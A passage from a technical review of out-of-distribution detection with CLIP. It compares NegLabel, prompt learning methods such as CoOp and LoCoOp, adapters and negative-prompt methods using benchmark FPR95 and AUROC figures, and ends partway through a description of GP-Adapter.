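Suppose the two negative labels are "fence" and "twig", with similarities, again invented, of 0.26 and 0.22 to the sparrow and 0.22 and 0.20 to the Bengal cat. At a temperature of 0.01, the cat scores above 0.999 and the sparrow 0.007. The two photographs that MCM could not separate are now at opposite ends of the scale, because the negative labels provide a fixed reference that reveals a poor fit to the ID names.

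Kim and Hwang use a temperature of 0.01 for NegLabel and 1 for MCM. At temperature 1, all 11,000 words in NegLabel would contribute almost equally, and every image would score close to one eleventh. The small differences between scores would reflect the average similarity to all ID names, which is not very informative for a beagle that resembles only a few of them. At 0.01, the best-fitting ID names and negative labels dominate the sums.

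Kim and Hwang report that, in Jiang and colleagues' tests, placing labels in phrases with a negative tone made detection worse, while positive phrases improved it. "The nice [label]" worked best, and most later work has kept it.

### Why the labels go into groups

With 10,000 negative labels, an ID image will sometimes match one of them by accident. If the image's similarity to that label exceeds its similarity to the correct ID name by 0.03, its score falls below 5%. Adding labels provides more evidence but also makes these accidental matches more likely. Kim and Hwang describe this as growing variance in the scores, which leads to more false positives.

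To reduce the effect of an accidental match, NegLabel randomly divides the negative labels into groups, usually 100 groups of 100, computes a score for each group, and averages the scores. The accidental match then lowers the score in only one group. If the image scores nearly 1 in the other 99, its average is still about 0.99. An OOD image usually resembles many unrelated words to some degree, so it scores low in most groups. Grouping also weakens the evidence from a single excellent match, for instance if "sparrow" is among the negative labels and no other negative label fits the bird.

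Kim and Hwang measured all these scores on the MOS benchmark with CLIP-B/16. The first five columns of figures are FPR95.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.28% | 39.33% | 44.94% | 57.98% | 43.63% | 90.63% |
| CLIPN | 23.94% | 26.17% | 33.45% | 40.83% | 31.10% | 93.10% |
| NegLabel | 2.30% | 23.23% | 39.85% | 46.49% | 27.97% | 93.78% |
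| NegLabel with grouping | 1.55% | 17.96% | 33.53% | 44.34% | 24.35% | 94.31% |

Grouping helps on all four sets and adds only a little arithmetic. Kim and Hwang leave it out of their main comparison, so the zero-shot result there is 27.97%. A fine-tuned model that uses grouping should be compared with the zero-shot result with grouping, 24.35%.

About half of NegLabel's average improvement over MCM comes from iNaturalist. Without that set, the ungrouped version of NegLabel has an average FPR95 of 36.5%, worse than CLIPN's 33.5%. Both MCM and NegLabel are much weaker on near-OOD sets. This is unsurprising for NegLabel, because words chosen to be far from the ID names are poor substitutes for classes close to those names.

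### How much depends on the word list

WordNet contains many botanical names, which should help with the plants of iNaturalist. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried NegLabel with other vocabularies, and their results suggest that the choice of vocabulary matters a good deal.

| Vocabulary for NegLabel | FPR95 on iNaturalist | FPR95 on SUN | FPR95 on Places | FPR95 on Textures | Average FPR95 |
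|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| 70,000 words from a part-of-speech collection | 3.25% | 25.93% | 43.09% | 50.11% | 30.59% |
| List of common English words | 65.43% | 24.22% | 34.83% | 67.75% | 48.06% |

With common words, NegLabel does worse on average than MCM, for which Peng and colleagues list 43.93%. The loss is concentrated in iNaturalist and Textures. On Places, common words work as well as WordNet, presumably because they already describe lagoons and fields. If the OOD images are likely to show specialised objects, such as machine parts or minerals, NegLabel would need a vocabulary that covers them. The usual benchmark figures are for WordNet and don't measure how NegLabel performs without such a vocabulary.

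A larger image encoder does much less. In the same experiments, replacing CLIP-B/16 with CLIP-L/14 lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 only from 25.40% to 24.81%.

### False negatives among the mined words

Peng and colleagues object that cosine distance between text embeddings is not a reliable measure of meaning. Some of the mined words will be related to an ID class, and Peng and colleagues call these words false negatives. An ID image that resembles one of them gets a lower score than it should.

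Their correction treats the vocabulary as a mixture. A share $\pi$ of the words is related to ID classes ("positive") and the rest is truly negative. Nobody knows which words are which, but an average over the negative words can be worked out from two other averages: take the average over the whole vocabulary, subtract $\pi$ times the average over positive words, and divide by $1-\pi$. Let $A$ be the summed exponentiated similarity to the ID names, $\bar{U}$ the average over $m$ vocabulary words, and $\bar{V}$ the average over positive words. The corrected score is

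$$S=\frac{(1-\pi)A/m}{(1-\pi)A/m+\bar{U}-\pi\bar{V}}$$

Because no list of positive words exists, Peng and colleagues make artificial ones by adding a little random noise to the embeddings of the ID names. They also select 12,000 vocabulary words from dense regions of the embedding space, to represent the whole vocabulary, instead of selecting the words farthest from the ID names. They set $\pi$ to 0.5 and keep the division into 100 groups.

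Average FPR95 on MOS fell from 25.40% to 22.37%, and AUROC rose from 94.21% to 94.52%. Three other image encoders also improved. It is less clear that the subtraction caused these gains. The noise is so slight that the artificial positive words almost coincide with the ID names, so $\bar{V}$ nearly equals $A$ divided by the number of classes. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $A$ then leaves a score that depends only on the ratio between $\bar{U}$ and $A$. NegLabel's score depends on the same ratio, so within a single group the two formulas would rank images almost identically if they used the same words. Most of the gain probably comes from the new choice of words, which would fit the finding that performance was stable over a wide range of $\pi$ values.

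### Words far from the names but close to the images

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* that the problem is instead how NegLabel chooses its words. It compares text with text, but CLIP was trained only to compare images with text, so a word can be far from all ID names and still lie close to some ID images.

They distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In the first, one negative label is more similar to the image than every ID name is. Their example is a photograph of a triceratops that matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than "triceratops". In the second, no single negative label is more similar than every ID name, but the negative labels together outweigh the ID names. This can easily happen with many negative labels. At a temperature of 0.01, an ID name with similarity 0.29 contributes about 8,100 times as much as a word with similarity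 0.20, so 10,000 such words outweigh it.

InterNeg therefore selects words by their distance from images. For each class, it averages the embeddings of 16 training images and measures the distance from this average to the class name. A word qualifies only if, for every class, it is farther from the average than the class name is. InterNeg keeps the 2,000 qualifying words that exceed these distances by the largest total.

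The diagnosis is plausible, but this fix helps little. Selecting words by image distance lowered average FPR95 from 25.40% to 24.12%. Kim and Hwang's run of NegLabel with grouping reached 24.35%, about a point better than the figure Xu and colleagues list for the method. The gain is therefore only slightly larger than the difference between two reports of the same baseline.

InterNeg's headline result is far better, with an FPR95 of 14.04% and an AUROC of 97.43%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from a second component, which learns from the test images. When an image scores below 0.35, InterNeg treats it as confidently OOD and searches for an artificial text embedding that matches it. If this embedding passes the same distance test, it joins the negative labels for later images, up to a maximum of 2,000. This component alone, combined with NegLabel's original words, reached an FPR95 of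 14.76%.

Such a detector is useful where OOD images arrive in a steady stream and resemble one another. But its score for an image depends on the images before it, whereas MCM and NegLabel score each image independently. Xu and colleagues describe InterNeg as requiring no training on ID data. It changes no weights, but it needs as many labelled images per class as prompt learning usually uses. In their tests, four images per class were enough for it to outperform the closest competitor.

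### When the names themselves carry little information

Better negative labels cannot help much if the similarities to the ID names are uninformative. Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, examine this problem on medical images using versions of CLIP trained on biomedical data, though they do not test negative labels. They are concerned that scores such as MCM reduce all the similarities from the encoder's last layer to a single number.

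On MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of tissue, MCM with UniMedCLIP had an average near-OOD AUROC of 47.25%, slightly worse than guessing. GL-MCM, which also uses image patches, raised it only to 47.53%, while CLASP reached 87.54%. CLASP compares the text with the output of several encoder layers and keeps every similarity instead of just the maximum. It then adds a compressed version of the visual features, fits one Gaussian distribution to unlabelled ID images, and scores a new image by its distance from that distribution.

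MIDOG is an unusually bad case for MCM, which depends on one name matching an image clearly better than the others. The benchmark has only one ID class, which Islam and colleagues describe with ten synonymous phrases, and there is no reason why an ID image should match one synonym better than the rest. Much of CLASP's advantage also comes from its use of 1,815 ID images. A Gaussian fitted to visual features alone already had an AUROC of 80.48%, and with a second model, BioMedCLIP, it reached 72.97%, compared with 70.63% for CLASP.

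Preserving the individual similarities seems to help on MIDOG. When Islam and colleagues kept only the highest similarity per layer, AUROC fell from 87.54% to 79.75%. The same change made almost no difference on chest X-rays, where results varied sharply with the type of shift. With eight phrases for the ID classes, CLASP reached 99.89% when the OOD images were X-rays of children, a covariate shift, but only 65.40% when they showed findings absent from the ID classes. MCM reached 54.18% in the second case. On X-rays, CLASP is therefore mostly successful at detecting differences in the patients or the images, and it remains weak at recognizing new classes.

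### Accuracy stays at the zero-shot level

None of these scores changes the label that an accepted image receives. The classifier still picks the ID name with the highest similarity, without using the negative labels. MCM and NegLabel therefore both have the pretrained model's accuracy of 66.60% on ImageNet-1k.

A user can raise accuracy somewhat without training. Ming and colleagues gained about two points with CLIP-B/16 by averaging several phrases per class, and the larger CLIP-L/14 reached 73.28%. Even with the averaged phrases, CLIP-B/16 is still about ten points less accurate than a linear classifier on its frozen image encoder. This gap is the main reason to train for a user who needs correct labels as well as rejections.

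## Prompt learning and adapters trained only to classify

Prompt learning and adapters can raise CLIP's accuracy with a few labelled images per class, without changing either encoder. Prompt learning adjusts the text around each class name, and adapters add a comparison with the labelled images. The original versions of both are trained only to classify. Their training includes no OOD images and doesn't reward low scores for them, so any effect on detection is a by-product.

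### CoOp learns the context around a name

Small changes to a prompt can matter a great deal. On Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, therefore proposed CoOp (Context Optimization), which learns the context from labelled images. For class $i$, the text encoder receives

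$$t_i=[v_1,v_2,\dots,v_M,c_i]$$

where $c_i$ is the word embedding of the class name and $v_1,\dots,v_M$ are trainable vectors of the same size, 512 numbers each. These vectors need not match any real word. They start from random values or from the embeddings of a phrase such as "a photo of a". Training then repeats four steps:

1. The frozen image encoder embeds a labelled image, and the frozen text encoder embeds the prompts of all $K$ classes.
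2. The cosine similarities $s_j$ between the image and the prompts go through a softmax at CLIP's own temperature.
3. The cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the correct class $y$.
4. The gradient passes back through the text encoder to the context vectors, which are the only part that changes.

The loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

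The softmax loss depends only on the differences between an image's similarities to the class names, so training doesn't directly control how similar the image is to those names overall.

All classes normally share the same context, but a variant gives each class its own, which helped on some tasks with closely related classes. With four shared context vectors, CoOp trains 2,048 parameters, compared with about 150 million in CLIP-B/16. With 16 images per class, CoOp improved on hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 on satellite images.

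### CoCoOp adjusts the context to each image

Context learned for one list of class names can work badly for another. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, a follow-up by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), trained CoOp on half the classes of each of the 11 datasets and tested it on the other half. Average accuracy on those new classes was 63.22%, compared with 74.22% for hand-written prompts. The comparison somewhat favours the hand-written prompts, which were tuned on all the classes, and the difference on ImageNet was only 0.26 points. Still, a user who trains CoOp on pets and later adds "sparrow" to the list may get a worse classifier for sparrows than the original CLIP.

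CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) adds a small network, the Meta-Net, which turns the image embedding into a vector $\pi(x)$. CoCoOp adds this vector to every context vector, so $v_m(x)=v_m+\pi(x)$ and the prompts differ from image to image. The Meta-Net compresses the 512-dimensional image embedding to 32 dimensions and expands it again. The Meta-Net and four context vectors together have 34,816 trainable parameters. CoCoOp uses the same loss as CoOp and keeps both encoders frozen.

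CoCoOp reached 71.69% on the new classes, much closer to the accuracy of the hand-written prompts. CoCoOp's extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues increased CoOp to 60 context vectors, giving it nearly as many parameters as CoCoOp, its accuracy on new ImageNet classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%, while CoCoOp reached 70.43%.

CoCoOp's drawback is that it requires more computation than CoOp. CoOp uses the same class embeddings for every image, but CoCoOp must run the text encoder again for every class each time it processes an image, which means 1,000 prompts per image on ImageNet. When CoCoOp is used as a detector, an OOD image also changes the class embeddings it is compared with, through a network that was not trained on such images.

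### Tip-Adapter stores the labelled images

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, left the prompts alone and stored the labelled images instead. The image encoder embeds each one, and the adapter keeps the embedding $f_n$ with its label $y_n$. A new image with embedding $f$ then gets a combined similarity to each class:

$$s_k^{\text{tip}}=s_k+\alpha\sum_{n:\,y_n=k}e^{-\beta(1-f\cdot f_n)}$$

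The first term is the image's usual similarity to the class name. The second adds up the image's closeness to the stored images of that class. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly a stored image's influence falls with distance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. At $\beta=5$, a stored image with similarity 0.9 contributes 0.61 before weighting by $\alpha$, and one with similarity 0.6 contributes 0.14.

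This basic version involves no training. Tip-Adapter-F starts from the stored embeddings and trains them by gradient descent to improve classification, keeping the labels and both encoders frozen. It trains far more parameters than CoOp, despite its reputation as a light method. With 16 images for each of 1,000 classes and embeddings of 512 numbers, it trains about 8.2 million parameters.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with 16 images per class and a smaller CLIP model, ResNet-50. Zero-shot accuracy was 60.33%, compared with 62.03% for Tip-Adapter, 62.95% for CoOp and 65.51% for Tip-Adapter-F. A linear classifier on the image encoder, which doesn't use text, reached only 56.13%, so using text helped with this little data. CoOp needed eight images per class to overtake the zero-shot model. It also took almost 15 hours to train, compared with five minutes for Tip-Adapter-F.

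### Five datasets and three scores

Ming and Li (*International Journal of Computer Vision*, 2024) ran the first systematic test of how these methods affect OOD detection. They used CLIP-B/16 and trained on 16 images per class from five ID datasets: Caltech-101, Food-101, Stanford Cars, Oxford Pets and ImageNet-1k. The OOD images came from the four MOS sets.

They compared three scores: the highest similarity without a softmax (here called raw similarity), the top softmax probability at CLIP's default temperature of 0.01, and MCM with a tuned temperature. On Caltech-101, whether training improved detection depended on the score. The three middle columns give average FPR95.

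| Method on Caltech-101 | Default softmax | Raw similarity | MCM | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.88% | 37.96% | 15.28% | 92.90% |
| Tip-Adapter | 16.15% | 13.86% | 6.19% | 95.01% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 20.05% | 14.78% | 6.07% | 95.66% |
| CoOp | 26.66% | 8.35% | 6.41% | 95.30% |
| CoCoOp | 19.13% | 5.94% | 5.02% | 95.00% |

With MCM, all four methods cut the error by more than half, and CoCoOp reduced it from 15.28% to 5.02%. With raw similarity, the reduction was larger, but the starting error was much higher. With the default softmax, the three trained methods did worse than the untrained model, so testing only that score would have suggested that training harms detection.

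Most of the gain with MCM came without any training. Tip-Adapter, which just stores the labelled images, reached 6.19%, and training the stored embeddings improved this by only 0.12 points. On Caltech-101, having 16 labelled images per class seems to matter more than how a method uses them.

A better scoring method can also help the zero-shot model. Ming and Li tried KL matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. They list an average FPR95 of 14.02% for the zero-shot model, but their four results for it average 8.46%. If those four results are right, KL matching lowers the zero-shot model's average from 15.28% to 8.46%, about two thirds of the way to CoCoOp's 5.02%. CoOp and Tip-Adapter-F, at 9.40% and 9.81% with KL matching, would then be slightly worse than the zero-shot model.

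The narrower datasets left less room for improvement. The zero-shot model with raw similarity had an FPR95 of 0.07% on both Cars and Pets. With MCM, the adaptation methods lowered FPR95 on Pets from 3.02% to between 0.24% and 0.90%, but dropping the softmax from the zero-shot model's score would have lowered it further without any training. The reason to train on these datasets is to improve classification accuracy. Tip-Adapter-F raised accuracy on Cars from 65.27% to 83.40%, and detection remained nearly perfect with either raw similarity or MCM.

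### Why the default softmax penalises training

Cross-entropy training pushes the probability of the correct class towards one at CLIP's low temperature, most easily by widening the gap between the similarity score of the best-matching class name and those of the other names. If the gap also widens for OOD images, their top probability also gets close to one. The softmax score at CLIP's default low temperature depends almost entirely on this gap, so its OOD detection would worsen more than that of MCM at a high temperature.

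Ming and Li's other results partly support this explanation. With the default softmax score, the untrained Tip-Adapter did better than zero-shot CLIP on Caltech-101, Food-101, Cars and Pets, while Tip-Adapter-F did worse on the first three. CoOp showed the same pattern, with its FPR95 rising from 14.07% to 23.23% on Food-101. But every method did better than zero-shot CLIP on Pets, and CoCoOp also did better on Food-101. This kind of training therefore risks overconfidence, to a degree that depends on the dataset and the method.

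MCM isn't always the best choice either. Ming and Li trained CoOp on Caltech-101 with five different image encoders. MCM was the best of the three scores with four of the encoders, but with ResNet-50, raw similarity did better (12.65% against MCM's 14.67%, where lower is better).

### A difference of a few degrees

To explain the improvement, Ming and Li measured the angle between each image embedding and the nearest class text embedding, where a smaller angle means higher raw similarity. On Caltech-101, CoOp and CoCoOp reduced the average angle for ID images and increased it for OOD images. CoCoOp reduced the ID angle more than CoOp did.

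The image encoder is frozen, so the image embeddings don't change. The class text embeddings move closer to those of ID images and further from those of OOD images. The angles change by only a few degrees, but that is a lot for CLIP, where an angle of 72.5° corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.30 and 75.5° to 0.25.

This account mostly describes the improvement rather than explaining it, since a better separation of angles is nearly the same thing as a better raw-similarity score. It is not obvious why the class texts should move away from OOD images that played no part in training. Perhaps each class text becomes more specific to its own class and so has less in common with everything else. This is compatible with Kim and Hwang's measurements on ImageNet-1k, where the class texts were further apart after CoOp training than before.

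### ImageNet-1k: a clear gain with MCM, a doubtful one with NegLabel

Three separate evaluations agree that 16-shot CoOp lowers MCM's FPR95 to about 37–38% when ImageNet-1k is ID and the MOS sets are OOD. Ming and Li measured an average of 37.74%, slightly better than the 38.17% for the much larger CLIP-L/14 without training. Kim and Hwang report a drop from 43.63% to 36.59%. *FA* (2025), a paper on another prompt-learning method, reports 42.63% for the zero-shot model and 37.89% for CoOp, with a standard deviation of 0.71 points.

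Much of this gain comes from one OOD set, Textures. Kim and Hwang report that FPR95 fell by 16.5 points on Textures but by less than two on Places. *FA* reports an even more uneven improvement, with a fall of 13.7 points on Textures and at most 2.5 on any other set.

Very small training sets can make detection worse. With one image per class, *FA* reports an average FPR95 of 44.24% for CoOp with MCM, which is worse than zero-shot. Results on iNaturalist also varied widely between runs. GL-MCM, which also uses image patches, worsened too, from 35.04% to 37.59%. In Ming and Li's tests on Caltech-101, both raw similarity and MCM improved with more training images.

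In the same one-image results, switching the score from MCM to GL-MCM lowered CoOp's FPR95 by 6.7 points without any change to the prompts. *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses MCM for CoOp but GL-MCM for its own method and for LoCoOp, a variant of CoOp with an added detection objective. Some of their advantage over CoOp may therefore come from the score rather than the training method.

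With NegLabel, 16-shot CoOp helps much less. Kim and Hwang found that average FPR95 fell only from 27.97% to 26.28%, and average AUROC rose from 93.78% to 94.10%. The drop in FPR95 depends on Places, where it fell by almost ten points. Averaged over the other three sets, FPR95 rose from 24.0% to 25.0%. Because so many Places images contain ID objects, the gain there is weak evidence of better detection. Grouping the negative labels, which needs no training, lowered the zero-shot model's average FPR95 to 24.35%.

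A likely reason is that CoOp's loss compares ID names only with one another. NegLabel needs an ID image to be closer to its own name than to any of the 10,000 negative labels, and CoOp's loss does nothing to ensure this. Peng and colleagues describe a later method, LAPT, which starts its prompts from negative labels and then tunes them, so the words used for detection are also used in training.

CoOp helps more on harder OOD images. In Kim and Hwang's tests on the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, CoOp with NegLabel lowered the average FPR95 from 75.85% to 62.96%, a larger gain than on MOS.

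### More images per class

Kim and Hwang's runs with more than 16 images per class allow a fairer comparison with the fine-tuned encoders. The table shows CoOp's results with NegLabel on MOS, and the columns for the four OOD sets give FPR95.

| Images per class | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 2.30% | 23.23% | 39.85% | 46.49% | 27.97% | 93.78% | 66.60% |
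| 16 | 4.95% | 25.76% | 30.07% | 44.35% | 26.28% | 94.10% | 71.95% |
| 256 | 4.28% | 29.34% | 29.07% | 34.25% | 24.23% | 95.16% | 72.96% |
| 512 | 3.59% | 34.54% | 30.80% | 31.01% | 24.98% | 94.97% | 73.61% |
| 1,024 | 4.54% | 33.76% | 30.19% | 31.73% | 25.05% | 95.09% | 74.07% |
| All | 5.14% | 32.80% | 32.23% | 32.81% | 25.75% | 94.89% | 73.97% |

On average, detection was best at 256 images per class and then got slightly worse, while accuracy kept rising up to 1,024. More images helped greatly on Textures but hurt on SUN, where every trained version did worse than the zero-shot model. The best model therefore depends on whether the user expects unfamiliar scenes or unfamiliar surfaces.

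In these results, fine-tuning the encoders does not always beat prompt learning. CoOp with 256 images per class has an average AUROC of 95.16%, compared with 95.13% for Kim and Hwang's own method, CMA, although they write that CMA outperforms CoOp at every number of shots. CoOp also does better than FLYP on both detection metrics.

The lead over CMA is too small to mean much, especially because Kim and Hwang repeated only the 16-shot runs with different random seeds. CMA remains clearly better on FPR95, at 19.93% against 24.23%, and on ID accuracy, at 82.64% against 72.96%. On OpenOOD v1.5, CoOp similarly has a slightly higher AUROC than CMA on the far-OOD sets with 512 images per class and on the near-OOD sets with all images, but a worse FPR95 in both cases. Training a few thousand parameters can therefore match full fine-tuning on AUROC, but a user who also needs correct labels would still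 have reason to fine-tune.

In Kim and Hwang's results, CoOp with MCM does slightly worse when trained on the full training set than on 512 or 1,024 images per class. Its FPR95 on the four OOD sets is 23.88%, 35.74%, 41.72% and 38.93%, which averages 35.07%, compared with 34.62% at 512 images per class and 34.20% at 1,024. Kim and Hwang list the full-set average as 29.10%, about five points better than for any smaller sample, but that does not match the four figures.

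## Few-shot tuning with an added detection objective

A loss term added to CoOp can train the model to give OOD images low scores, but a user with a few labelled ID photographs rarely has OOD images to train on. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as parts of the ID photographs that don't show the labelled object, or learned texts that represent anything outside the classes.

### Background patches

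A photograph labelled "beagle" usually also contains other things, such as grass. CoOp moves the text embedding for "beagle" towards the embedding of the whole image, so it may also move closer to grass, and a photograph of a lawn may then score too high for "beagle". *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to reject grass, using those regions of the training images as examples.

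The image encoder of CLIP-B/16 divides a picture into 14 × 14 patches, and CLIP's existing layers can project each patch into the space it shares with text. At every training step, LoCoOp compares the patches with all 1,000 class texts. If the photograph's true class is not among the 200 classes most similar to a patch, the patch counts as OOD. The cut-off is generous because a patch of beagle fur could fit many other dog breeds. The loss is

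$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}-\lambda H(p_j),\qquad H(p_j)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{jk}\log p_{jk}$$

where $p_j$ holds the class probabilities of an OOD patch $j$ and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The entropy $H$ is highest when the patch is equally similar to every class text, so training pushes the predictions for background towards complete uncertainty. It takes about 1.4 times as long as CoOp.

With 16 images per class, the added term lowered average FPR95 on MOS from 36.83% to 33.98% with MCM, and from 30.67% to 28.66% with GL-MCM, which also scores patches. Switching CoOp from MCM to GL-MCM lowered FPR95 by 6.2 points, more than twice the reduction from the added term with either score. ID accuracy fell slightly, from 72.1% to 71.7%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because grass, for example, helps the model recognise a dog, and the added term teaches the model to ignore it.

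The exact cut-off matters little. With a cut-off of 980 instead of 200, only about one patch per image counts as OOD, yet LoCoOp still clearly outperformed CoOp. But at zero, every patch counts as OOD, including those that show the beagle, and detection got worse. The selection can also be wrong at a reasonable cut-off, because it uses only one label per photograph. A patch showing a tennis ball beside the beagle may count as OOD even though "tennis ball" is an ImageNet class.

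### Negative prompts for each class

NegPrompt, introduced in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024), adds learned texts instead of image patches. It first trains an ordinary CoOp prompt and freezes it, then trains two more contexts that are meant to express something like "not a beagle" when combined with the class name. All classes share these two contexts, so 1,000 classes have 2,000 negative prompts.

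Write $t_k$ for the ordinary text embedding of class $k$, $\tilde t_{l,k}$ for its $l$-th negative prompt, and $P$ for the number of negative prompts per class. The loss for the second stage has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\frac{1}{KP}\sum_{l,k}\log q_{l,k}(x)}_{\text{separation from images}}-\underbrace{\frac{\beta}{KP}\sum_{l,k}\tilde t_{l,k}\cdot t_k}_{\text{closeness to the class}}+\underbrace{\frac{\gamma}{KP(P-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{l\neq m}\tilde t_{l,k}\cdot\tilde t_{m,k}}_{\text{diversity}}$$

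Here $q_{l,k}(x)$ is the probability of one negative prompt for an ID image $x$, from a softmax over all the negative prompts. The weights are $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. The second term keeps negative prompts near their class, since texts far from everything would be useless. The third term keeps the two negative prompts of a class from becoming identical.

Li and colleagues say the first term drives negative prompts away from ID images. But it only rewards equal probabilities, so it reaches its minimum whenever an image is equally similar to all the negative prompts, however high that similarity is. Their measurements show the intended result on average, with ID images closer to the ordinary prompts and OOD images closer to the negative ones, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

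NegPrompt's score is MCM with the negative prompts added to the denominator of the softmax. With 16 images per class, it reached an average FPR95 of 23.01% and an AUROC of 94.81% on MOS, with the same ID accuracy as CoOp. But the reported advantage over CoOp is too large. Li and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 51.68% for CoOp, but its results on the four OOD sets average 38.94%, which reduces the gain from about 28 points to 16. They also used a pretrained model from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation, but copied the LoCoOp figures from a paper that used OpenAI's release. If the weights differ, that may account for part of the gap between NegPrompt and LoCoOp.

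Because the negative contexts are separate from the class names, they can be used with classes that had no training images. When Li and colleagues trained on only 100 of the 1,000 classes and inserted the other names afterwards, FPR95 rose only to 25.86%, compared with 37.09% for LoCoOp under the same restriction. Training order matters far more than the number of classes. Training the ordinary and negative prompts together, instead of in two stages, gave an FPR95 of 90.07% and lowered accuracy to 62.8%.

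On splits inside ImageNet, where ID and OOD classes are often related, the two methods differ more. With half of the hunting dogs as ID and other four-legged animals as OOD, NegPrompt had an FPR95 of 7.60%, compared with 56.40% for zero-shot MCM and 61.09% for LoCoOp. Background patches probably contain little that helps distinguish one furry animal from another. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and the other 900 as OOD, Li and colleagues list an AUROC of 98.83% and an FPR95 of 41.44% for LoCoOp, which must be a mistake. At that FPR95, the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images rank below 41.44% of the OOD images, so AUROC can be at most about 97.9%.

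LSN also learns negative prompts for each class. According to *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), it uses the similarities to positive and negative prompts together. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) combines prompts that contain fixed OOD labels with prompts whose labels are also learned, and pushes both away from ID images.

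### Outliers cropped from ID images

OOD images are hard to detect when they share features with ID classes, as wolves do with dogs. In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) try to make such images from the training photographs. They take 256 random crops of each photograph and use the pretrained CLIP to compare them with its class description. The 32 most similar crops become ID examples, and the 32 least similar, which might show a paw and some carpet, become outliers.

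Training then adjusts one prompt per class and 100 OOD prompts that contain no class name. Let $A(x)$ be the summed exponentiated similarity of a crop to the class prompts and $N(x)$ the same sum for the OOD prompts. The loss terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{A+N},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\log\frac{A}{A+N},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c<d}h_c\cdot h_d$$

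where $h_c$ is the embedding of the $c$-th OOD prompt and $C$ is 100. The first term applies to ID crops and the second to outliers, while the third keeps the OOD prompts different from one another. The total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$.

A more obvious choice for the second term would be $-\log\frac{N}{A+N}$, but Bai and colleagues found that the version above trained better. This may be because its gradients are small for outliers that still look ID, whereas the obvious version's gradients are largest there. Some of those outliers probably do show the labelled object, because the method always takes the bottom 32 crops, even from a close-up in which every crop shows fur. Small gradients limit the harm from these mislabelled crops.

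The detection score is $A/(A+N)$, which is NegLabel's formula with 100 learned prompts in place of 10,000 mined words. With four images per class, Bai and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 26.08%, compared with 38.24% for LoCoOp. These averages exclude SUN, where their method did worse than LoCoOp (42.03% against 33.06%). They justify the exclusion by reporting that 145 of the 400 SUN images they inspected belonged to ID classes. This is a serious defect, but they kept Places, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found an even larger share of images with ID objects.

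With SUN included, ID-like prompts average 30.07%. The LoCoOp figures in this comparison use MCM, but LoCoOp does better with GL-MCM. Miyai and colleagues report that LoCoOp with GL-MCM averaged 29.61% over the same four sets with four images per class. The apparent 12-point lead of ID-like prompts therefore depends on leaving out SUN and scoring LoCoOp with MCM. ID-like prompts still have a clear advantage on iNaturalist and Textures, and LoCoOp has one on the two scene collections.

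The crops themselves seem to help. In a separate test with one image per class, training on them gave an average FPR95 of 24.94%, compared with 61.83% for bird photographs and 57.15% for random noise. Training on outliers unrelated to the ID images does little to help the prompts learn where a class ends.

### Two methods from 2026

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Fine-Tuned CLIP-OOD Detection Method with Double Loss Constraint*, observe that the attention of CLIP's image encoder often spreads to regions outside the ID object, a problem similar to the one behind LoCoOp. Their method, DOT-OOD, uses one loss to align images with the core meaning of their class and another to push different classes apart. It also improves the image features with optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions with the least total movement.

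Lu and colleagues report that, with 16 images per class on the ImageNet-1k benchmark, AUROC rose from 94.48% for the best earlier method to 96.57%, and FPR95 fell by over 10%. The earlier method's AUROC is already higher than both 16-shot results in Kim and Hwang's MOS comparison, which were 94.10% for CoOp with NegLabel and 92.59% for LoCoOp with MCM. Either the earlier method was stronger than these two or the set-up was more favourable, so the gain of about two points can't simply be added to Kim and Hwang's figures. A direct comparison would need the same CLIP-B/16 weights, OOD images and score.

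Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026), in *GP-Adapter*, do not add a training objective at all. They keep CLIP frozen and estimate how uncertain its similarities are, using Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new point from its similarity to stored points, and it also gives a variance, which grows as the new point gets farther from them. GP-Adapter builds one process per class from the 16 labelled images and another from text prompts. Every stored point has the target value 1. For a new image embedding $z$, the prediction $\mu$ and variance $v$ of one process are

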